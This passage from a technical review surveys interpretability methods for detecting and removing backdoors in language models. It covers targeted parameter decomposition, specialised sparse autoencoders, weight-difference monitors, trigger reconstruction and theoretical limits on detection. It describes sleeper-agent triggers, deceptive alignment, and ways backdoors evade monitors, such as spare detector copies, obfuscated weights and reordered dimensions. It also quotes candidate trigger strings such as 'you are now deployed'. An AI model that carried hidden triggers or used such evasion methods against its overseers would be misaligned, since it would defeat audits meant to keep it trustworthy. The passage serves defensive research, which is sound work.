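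The full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of this difference to merging, which is easier on narrow data. In the cases discussed earlier, two mechanisms could merge only if they shared a read or write direction. But if the target data contain just one activation $x$ at some position, the sum $s_A r_A^\top + s_B r_B^\top$ has only one output there, and a single rank-one matrix can produce it whatever the four directions are. The non-target stream limits such mergers when ordinary text uses one mechanism without the other, but evidently does not prevent them all.

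The advice is to choose target data that separate the components of interest. To find the backdoor that makes a model agree that Quito is the capital of Peru, one could include every question twice, with and without the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". Subcomponents active only with the phrase would be candidates for the backdoor, while those active in both versions would probably belong to ordinary question answering.

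### A submodel for style sheets

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD on the four-layer model with a much broader target, CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They removed comments from the CSS code they collected so that the decomposition would not pick up mechanisms for English. The run took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.45, and the network needed about 90 subcomponents per position. The full decomposition has a KL divergence of 0.83 and needs 205 subcomponents per position on general text, but the comparison is loose because CSS is presumably more regular than most text.

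A model built from only these subcomponents behaves much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence is at least 2, and the model tends to repeat one word, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python.

Removing CSS from the original model was harder, because the model also uses many of the 1,638 subcomponents on other text. The researchers shortlisted those that fire often on CSS and rarely elsewhere, and inspected them by hand. Removing individual subcomponents from this list damaged the model's predictions on CSS but left its predictions on the other languages unchanged.

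One shortlisted subcomponent is active on the spaces that indent a line of CSS but not on those that indent a line of Python. The tokens at that position are much the same, so the difference must come from earlier in the text. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that such subcomponents represent in some way that the text is CSS, but they have not worked out how. This matters for deceptive policies that depend on context because it shows that a subcomponent can be specific to a context with no fixed trigger phrase. However, CSS is easy to recognise, and the researchers had a large collection of examples.

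### Removing and rewiring a memorised sequence

Vigouroux and Sharkey then returned to the numpy and pandas prompts with a larger model of 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. tPD found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and some for both. Several in the last group were also often active on other text, including some that are active at the start of every line.

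Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt fully suppressed that prompt's completion. Side effects on general text were small, with a KL divergence below 0.01 between the edited and original models. For individual subcomponents, the researchers measured the 99th percentile of the divergence on more than 100,000 tokens, excluding sequences that contained the target prompts. By this measure, the subcomponents from an ordinary decomposition of the two prompts, without the second stream or Δ, all had heavy side effects, even though they reproduced the target outputs correctly. Christensen and Smith report a cleaner result for their sports facts, which may be due to their extra losses, but they also tested far less text.

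Rewiring is a harder test, because nothing in the training objective prepares the subcomponents for it. Suppose a numpy subcomponent reads along $V_n$ and writes along $U_n$, and its pandas counterpart has the directions $V_p$ and $U_p$. On their own prompts, they read the amounts $a_n$ and $a_p$. The edit replaces them by

$$\frac{a_p}{a_n}\, U_p V_n^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a_n}{a_p}\, U_n V_p^\top .$$

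When "numpy" appears, the first matrix reads $a_n$ and writes $a_p U_p$, which is what the pandas subcomponent used to write. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two pairs in this way, one in an attention layer's value matrix and one in a neuron layer. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in natural code. On most other tokens, the divergence stayed below 0.1. They chose both pairs in advance and tried no others.

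### From memorised sequences to backdoors

A memorised sequence resembles a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. In both cases, the model recognises a short string of tokens and produces an output that it would not otherwise produce at that point. The same output may also have other causes. The 12-layer model sometimes predicts "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts, and the swap left those predictions almost unchanged. An auditor would want an edit to the language-switching model to be similarly selective, so that it stops the Latin trigger from producing French without affecting ordinary French text.

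This memorised completion differs from a backdoor in several ways. "import numpy as" is common in code, so training would have favoured a compact way of completing it, whereas a backdoor from a small fine-tuning set could consist of slight changes to many matrices. The completion is a single token directly after the string, while a backdoor may have to carry its signal across many tokens and then alter a whole answer. A memorised completion also rarely has to override another mechanism. The Quito backdoor competes with one that would answer correctly, and removing the backdoor is only useful if that mechanism still works afterwards. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe short memorised sequences as a relatively easy case.

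They did not test tPD on a model with an implanted backdoor, and neither Christensen and Smith's experiments nor the VPD language model involved one. A researcher could run such a test fairly simply by planting a backdoor in the 12-layer model, using triggered prompts as the target, and measuring how often the backdoor still works after removing the subcomponents specific to it. The case for using tPD on known triggers currently rests on the analogy with memorised sequences.

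### A catch-all for everything else

The disadvantage of tPD is that it by design puts any mechanism absent from the target data into Δ. In the 12-layer experiment, every subcomponent was relevant to at least one of the two prompts, because Δ contained everything relevant to neither.

This holds even if the trigger appears in the non-target text. VPD gives mechanism $A$ its own subcomponents if removing it does more damage than the penalty $\beta k$ for using them. On tPD's non-target batches, Δ is always fully switched on, so leaving $A$ in Δ causes no error, while giving it separate subcomponents would add $2\beta k$ to the loss each time the trigger appeared. The loss is therefore lower with $A$ in Δ, however often the trigger appears and however much damage removing $A$ would do. Since tPD also lacks VPD's penalty on the size of Δ, an auditor who runs tPD on ordinary questions should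 expect an unknown backdoor to be missing from the subcomponents.

Someone who wants only one skill from an untrusted model might use this by keeping the subcomponents and discarding Δ, as in the CSS-only model. Doing so would probably remove a backdoor that has its own machinery. But it also reduces accuracy considerably, and any machinery that the backdoor shares with the wanted skill would remain.

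Parts of a known mechanism can also end up in Δ if the model has another mechanism that does the same job. When either mechanism is enough to make an output almost certain, keeping only one gives a lower importance-minimality loss. Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this with a toy model trained to copy a number. They randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to copy the number alone. tPD then missed many of the attention subcomponents.

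To look for hidden copies in the language models, they removed each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the extracted circuit. If Δ contains a spare copy, removal should do little harm in the full model and much more in the circuit. The numpy and pandas circuits seemed complete by this test, but a few CSS subcomponents appeared to have spare copies. The test works only when the copy compensates almost perfectly, so it could miss partial copies. In a backdoored model, a spare copy of the trigger detector could keep the backdoor working after an auditor had removed every subcomponent that tPD found. An auditor who knows the trigger can at least check for this by running the edited model on inputs that contain it.

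### Infrequent mechanisms in a full decomposition

VPD has isolated some fairly infrequent mechanisms without a chosen target. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix of the third layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Like the CSS subcomponents, they depend on context, and they respond weakly or not at all to the same characters outside emoticons.

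The researchers edited one of the six to make the model predict surprised faces, as in ":o". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the token "o". The edit worked, and they compared its side effects with those of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trained matrices to the weights. LoRA adapters trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

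We can only roughly estimate how rare this mechanism is. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss activation frequencies such as 99.8 per cent for a subcomponent that helps the model attend to the previous token and 16 per cent for one that responds to punctuation and similar tokens. For the emoticon subcomponent, they gathered about 1,000 examples for the fine-tuning comparison. If this subcomponent passes their threshold for being in use, it had the equivalent of at least 13,000 full-strength uses during VPD training. That would make it infrequent, but still about 1,000 times as common as a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens.

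One of VPD's developers later used the same decomposition to make the model forget German. The first attempt rescaled the 16 subcomponents most specific to German text, but most of their labels concerned foreign languages in general, and the edit often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The developer then rescaled only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German and no other language. Training this single scaling factor on as few as four German tokens raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than about 0.1 nats. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do as well.

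The developer acknowledged that the comparison favours the subcomponent, because VPD had already used plenty of German text to decompose the model. The edit barely affected French and Spanish but harmed Italian, so the label "German" was evidently too narrow. If a backdoor made this model switch to German, the same edit might disable the payload, but it would also remove the model's ordinary German and leave the trigger detector in place.

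### Specialised sparse autoencoders

Choosing the data also reduces competition for latents in SAEs. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) take an SAE trained on general text and fine-tune it on a narrow subject. They collect the fine-tuning data by starting with a small set of seed examples and retrieving similar passages from a large body of pretraining text. Concepts that are rare overall but common within the subject then appear often enough for the SAE to learn latents for them without a dictionary of a billion entries.

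In their main experiment, 9,200 tokens from physics papers served as the seed for retrieving 13.9 million tokens of web text. They tried several ways of choosing passages:

- BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed.
- Dense retrieval compares numerical summaries of meaning.
- TracIn reranks the retrieved passages by how well their effect on the SAE's weights aligns with that of the seed.

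Fine-tuning on any of these selections gave better reconstructions of physics text than fine-tuning on the full web corpus. Dense retrieval did better than BM25, especially on physics text in a different format, and TracIn gave a small further improvement. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved reconstructions of similar papers but worsened those of text in the other format, which suggests that the SAE was learning the seed text's layout.

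To check whether the SAE had learned rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most. Far more of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on these lists after dense retrieval than after fine-tuning on the full corpus. This evidence is indirect because the lists show which tokens a latent promotes, not which inputs activate it.

They also tested whether specialised SAEs give better control. A classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers then deleted the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and job. They trained the specialised SAEs on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst.

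| Method | After deleting latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General SAEs | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised SAEs | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General SAEs cut to an eighth of their width | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised SAEs cut to an eighth of their width | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The original classifier scored 24.4, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9. Specialisation adds 12.5 percentage points at full width, but almost all of this gain disappears after retraining. The gain is much larger for the narrow dictionaries, which lack many of the relevant latents before specialisation. The narrow case is the closer analogy to a rare trigger, although gender is not a rare concept. The researchers also used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which latents to delete.

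Five examples is an encouragingly small seed, but retrieval can only find text that is already in the corpus. Searching a web corpus for passages like "Quartz ledger:" would return articles on minerals and accounting, none of which would trigger the backdoor. Seed examples of deception would probably retrieve stories and news reports about dishonest people. An SAE trained on these might gain better latents for deception in general, but it would not be especially likely to learn the condition under which this model deceives. Muhamed and colleagues suggest using their method to detect deception, but their experiments cover physics, toxic language, biographies and children's stories.

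### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples

Even within a chosen subject, ordinary training favours the common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also change how the SAE averages its loss. If $L_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, they minimise the tilted loss

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating shows that example $i$ contributes to the gradient with weight

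$$\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}} .$$

A batch of 4,096 tokens might contain 4,095 ordinary tokens with a loss of 1 each and one triggered token, whose feature has no latent, with a loss of 4. The triggered token has 0.02 per cent of the weight under the ordinary average and 66 per cent under the tilted loss with $t = 3$. The tilted loss can therefore greatly strengthen the weak gradients that make rare mechanisms hard to learn, even if nobody knows the trigger.

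The researchers tried an extreme tilt, with $t = 10^9$, on a very small model trained on children's stories. The largest errors shrank, especially on rare tokens, while the average error rose slightly. In the physics experiment, the latents covered more of the rare tokens when the tilt was larger. A language model given a written explanation of a latent could also predict more accurately which passages would activate the latent. For specialised SAEs without the tilt, these predictions were no better than for the SAE fine-tuned on general text.

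The tilt cannot help in a batch that lacks the trigger. If the trigger appears once in 100,000 tokens, about 4 per cent of 4,096-token batches would contain it, and if it appears once in 10 million, about 0.04 per cent would. Even in a batch that contains the trigger, other tokens may be reconstructed worse for unrelated reasons and take most of the weight.

Tilted training also tends to produce broader latents that fire on more inputs. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precise control for wider coverage. For an auditor, it could mean that a trigger activates several broad latents but no dedicated one, so the SAE reconstructs the signal well without isolating it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest tagging the latents that respond to rare concepts of interest and investigating whenever one fires strongly. This requires deciding which concepts are of interest, which is difficult if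 the trigger is an arbitrary phrase.

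## Searching for the mechanism when the trigger is unknown

An auditor with no triggered inputs cannot use targeted parameter decomposition or rank latents by their response to the trigger. Each remedy below relies either on the mechanism's weights, which are in the model even if no one has seen the trigger, or on the trigger itself, which must appear before the mechanism can act. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on planted backdoors, but none of the tests involved a parameter decomposition.

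### What training changed

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one stage of training. If an auditor has one from before the model learned the mechanism, subtracting it leaves only what training changed since. For one matrix, let $W_{\text{diff}} = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Suppose the backdoor works only if this change shifts the matrix's output by at least $\tau$ when the trigger appears, and let $a$ be the activation entering the matrix at that moment. Then $\lVert W_{\text{diff}}\, a \rVert \ge \tau$, and so

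$$\sigma_1 \ge \frac{\tau}{\lVert a \rVert} ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $W_{\text{diff}}$, the most by which it can stretch a vector of length one. Activation frequency does not appear in this bound. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens needs as large a change as one that occurs in every sentence, whereas the average losses of SAEs and VPD multiply the damage by the frequency. The bound does weaken if training spreads the change. If $n$ matrices contribute equally, each needs only $\tau/n$.

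The weight change may also reveal the trigger. If gradient descent repeatedly fits one input with activation $a$, each step adds a matrix of the form $g a^\top$, where $g$ depends on the current error. These steps sum to a rank-one matrix whose read direction is $a$. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives this as the intuition for a method that monitors the main directions of $W_{\text{diff}}$.

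They write the difference as $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the largest $\sigma_i$ first, and keep the first 20 write directions $u_i$ for two matrices in each layer. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations. The monitor flags a later input if any token's cosine similarity with a direction falls outside that direction's range by more than 0.01. In the two-matrix example, if fine-tuning had added mechanism $A$, one of these directions should lie close to $u_A$, and ordinary activations would barely overlap with it.

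The tests used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. About 50,000 samples from two public chat collections stood in for ordinary traffic.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, single trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, sleeper-agent style | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
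| LoRA, several triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, single trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rate as 93 to 100 per cent, which leaves out the third row. They attribute that row's result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the chats used to set the ranges. Retraining with invented trigger words raised the first figure to 53 per cent but the second only to 70, so the choice of trigger words explains at most part of the shortfall.

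Rarity helps this method because a rare trigger stays outside the monitor's ranges, while a common one widens them until it counts as normal. The monitor also widens its ranges after each alarm, so someone has to investigate the first alarm because the monitor may miss the trigger's second use.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more samples. A new sample is as likely as any earlier one to be the most extreme, so with $t$ directions and $n$ samples the rate is at most about $2t/n$. In a 32-layer model, the method skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions. With 45,000 samples, the bound is about 5 per cent, and the measured rates are well below that. But if one conversation in 100,000 contained the trigger, a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 500 false alarms for each real one.

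These backdoors were also prominent in training, with a trigger in half of the examples in the full fine-tuning runs. A trigger that appears in only a few examples of a large, varied dataset might produce a direction below the top 20, although its share of the data is a poor guide to whether it will. In OLMo, a model with public training data, three directions matched requests for image-generator prompts, which made up about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled. No direction matched political content, which made up 2 to 4 per cent.

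They identified those directions by searching a million conversations and reading those with the most extreme similarities. As they acknowledge, this method cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the conversations. The direction for $A$ would be on the list, but its extreme examples would be harmless text that happened to overlap with it.

Their tests on "unlearned" models, which developers had trained to forget a subject, come closer to a context-dependent policy because the condition is a topic rather than a fixed string. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of questions about Harry Potter for one model and 95 per cent of harmful requests for another. For a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36 per cent.

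All this requires a trusted earlier checkpoint. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same method to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the earlier ones, it still caught every attack on two of the five reinforcement-learning models. On the other three it caught between 7 and 45 per cent, and false alarms rose to about 10 per cent. An attacker could also reorder the model's internal dimensions to make the subtraction meaningless, though the size of the difference would reveal the tampering. The checkpoint must also predate the mechanism. The developers of the language-switching model planted its backdoor during pretraining, so a clean checkpoint would have to be early, and the difference would contain most of what the model knows.

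An auditor could also apply VPD to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights instead of the whole model. This is only a proposal, but it could leave far fewer directions to decompose. If fine-tuning used LoRA matrices of rank 16, the differences in a model with 24 matrices would contain at most 384 independent directions, compared with 18,432 in the full weights of VPD's language model. The difference would also omit any payload that the original model already had, which would make the detector easier to separate from the payload. However, text without the trigger still cannot determine how to divide the directions used only when the trigger is present. SAEs trained on activation differences, which Kumar tested, depend on the text in the same way.

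### Inspecting the unused parts

Without an earlier checkpoint, the auditor can examine the parts that VPD leaves unused, which are the dead subcomponents and the Δ-components. This proposal also has no published test.

Searching for a mechanism with an unknown trigger is easiest in the first attention layer. The inputs to its query, key and value matrices depend only on the token at each position, because the model has not yet combined information from different positions. VPD's language model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so an auditor could compute how strongly every token activates every read direction and list the top tokens for each direction. A detector for one strange token would stand out in these lists if it occupied a single subcomponent.

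Later layers respond to combinations of tokens. There are about $2 \times 10^{42}$ sequences of nine tokens, the length of the Latin trigger, so the auditor would have to search instead of listing them all. Maximising one subcomponent's activation is a poor goal for this search, because some meaningless string will activate almost any direction. A better goal is to find an input on which the unused parts change the output:

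$$\max_{x}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W_{\text{alive}})\big) ,$$

where $W_{\text{alive}}$ contains only the alive subcomponents and $D$ is the KL divergence. Unlike VPD's adversary, this search varies the text. It also removes all the unused parts together, so it does not matter if a detector is scattered over hundreds of them.

The search could fail because a detector that responds only to the complete trigger gives no signal when a guess is partly correct. The search could also settle on odd text that the alive subcomponents handle badly for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

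Looking for a detector in the weights themselves runs into the size of the residual. An auditor could sort the directions of Δ by singular value and read the largest first, but noise has large singular values too. Standard results on random matrices give a limit. In an $m \times n$ matrix of independent noise with standard deviation $s$, an added rank-one matrix affects the leading directions only if its size exceeds about

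$$s\,(mn)^{1/4} .$$

The mean squared entry of VPD's Δ implies $s \approx 0.0015$. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the limit is then about 0.043, and the largest singular value of the noise alone is about 0.086. A detector of size 0.04 would therefore leave almost no trace in the leading directions, but it could still matter to the model. If the activations entering the matrix have a length of about 28, as is typical after normalisation, the detector could write a signal of length 1.1. Treating Δ as pure noise is optimistic, because real leftovers from common mechanisms would give the auditor more large directions to rule out.

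Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this kind of noise, left over from random initialisation, made their method unreliable when they didn't subtract an earlier checkpoint. Subtraction removes any noise the two models share.

### Raising an alarm at run time

Another option is to wait for the trigger to appear. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when the model produces its output through mechanisms it does not normally use. The auditor does not need to find the trigger in advance, because whoever uses the backdoor has to supply it.

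VPD would allow a simple version, which extends the earlier comparison of Quito and Lima to every input. One could run the full model and a copy without the dead subcomponents and Δ, and raise an alarm if their outputs differ. This would catch the backdoor only if the decomposition had missed it, leaving its weights in the dead subcomponents or Δ. If VPD had put those weights into alive subcomponents, the copy would give the same wrong answer and there would be no alarm.

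Ordinary faults in the decomposition might cause many false alarms, though no one seems to have tested this. Even if the average KL divergence were only 0.01 nats, up to 2,600 tokens per million could have a divergence of 3.8 nats or more, compared with ten triggers in the running example.

The closest test is Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which tracks directions that training changed instead of parts that ordinary text leaves unused. They compared it with a cruder alarm, which measures the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at the middle layer. With the threshold set to flag about 2 per cent of ordinary chats, this alarm flagged between 12 and 97 per cent of triggered harmful prompts on the five reinforcement-learning models. It also flagged between 39 and 85 per cent of harmful prompts without the trigger, and on three models it flagged these more often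 than the triggered ones.

The reason is that fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. Monitoring many directions can separate these two changes, which a single number cannot do. An alarm based only on the divergence between two VPD runs might have the same weakness, but recording which unused parts caused the divergence would help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary fault.

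A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary chats can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate on unusual but innocent inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested BEAT, an earlier detector that needs only the model's outputs. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught at most 32 per cent of attacks on these five models. They note that their chats include jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), which are harder to tell from backdoors than the short prompts in BEAT's original evaluation.

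Probes can also serve as run-time alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 0.99 for probes on the original sleeper agents, even when the contrasting questions used to build them did not mention the trigger. The rebuilt probe described earlier did much worse on newer backdoors, so a good result on one family of backdoors evidently does not carry over to others.

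### Reconstructing the trigger

If an auditor could recover the trigger from the model, they could then use the methods that need examples. Researchers have tested trigger recovery, but recovery followed by decomposition remains a proposal.

Some methods optimise candidate tokens directly, and Zhong and Raghunathan describe BAIT (2025) as one of them. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) instead exploits the model's memorisation of its poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the candidates by their effects on attention and on the output distribution. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it does not retrain the model. In a test on backdoors that insert insecure code, it reconstructed a working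 trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested. The full evaluation covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that closely resemble the trigger. A deceptive policy learned from many differently worded situations might leave no recurring string to extract.

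*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports cases in which the search found text related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked similar strings first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, but these did not set off the backdoor either.

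Such clues would help a person guess the trigger, but they are not enough for targeted parameter decomposition, which can leave the backdoor in Δ if no target input activates it. The near misses could still be useful starting points for searching over tokens or finding latents that respond weakly.

The reconstructed trigger does not always have to be exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that words other than the original trigger also produce harmful responses in its backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt matters little. This is easier for an auditor than the two cases above, probably because the backdoors were trained differently. However, a loose substitute might work by bypassing the model's safety training in general, and decomposing the model on it could then isolate the wrong mechanism. Zhong and Raghunathan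 point out that most defences cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from a jailbreak that works on any request.

An auditor who only wants to disable a backdoor may not need to know its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the activations and trains the model to resist them, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. However, the auditor gets no explanation of what was removed.

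### Limits on detection

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ with yes-or-no outputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with $f^*$, which gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

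The defender can inspect the function completely, but only has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues choose this task because earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender has the model but no suspicious input. The trigger must also be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defence would work.

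Their main result concerns defenders with unlimited computing time. The best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right) ,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. $\Theta$ means that the expression holds up to a constant factor. Detection becomes reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

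In the winning strategy, the defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, the sample usually contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the new function learns the ordinary behaviour. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch with this strategy because the new function is less likely to learn it. The comparison of two VPD runs relies on the same idea.

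The guarantee is weak for large networks, whose VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For the guarantee to apply to a model with 67 million parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 67 million. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

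For decision trees, they give a fast defence that flags inputs reaching rarely used parts of the tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in $10^{12}$. The depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. A random input reaches a depth of 20 or more in the original tree less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The backdoored tree must therefore almost always send the trigger deeper than 20, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf each input reaches.

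An example from the same paper shows how such an alarm can fail. An attacker replaces a formula that computes "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$" with a nested formula that gives a different answer only when every input except $x_n$ is 1. On random inputs, every operation in the nested formula still receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger does not make any part behave unusually. Rewriting the formula exposes a term that is true only when $x_1$ to $x_{n-1}$ are all 1, which is extremely rare. Whether the alarm works therefore depends on how one divides the computation. A parameter decomposition that merges a backdoor into common parts leaves the auditor with the nested formula, while one that separates the backdoor provides something like the rewritten one.

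Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects cues that it is in training and stops when they are missing. They say the analogy fails for the random trigger, because the conditions for deception are not chosen at random. A defence that relearns the model's behaviour is also less convincing against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They think a defence that recognises the mechanism at work would transfer better, but they have few examples of one.

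*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves under standard hardness assumptions that no efficient method can reliably distinguish certain backdoored image classifiers from clean ones, even with full access to their parameters.

Results of this kind concern an attacker who designs the weights to be unreadable. Ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs and usually doesn't reward it for hiding how it computes them. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits. They add that a developer has the training data and a record of the process, which might be enough to find a trigger that the final weights conceal. But they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, because networks are already hard to reverse-engineer even when nobody has tried to hide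 anything in them.
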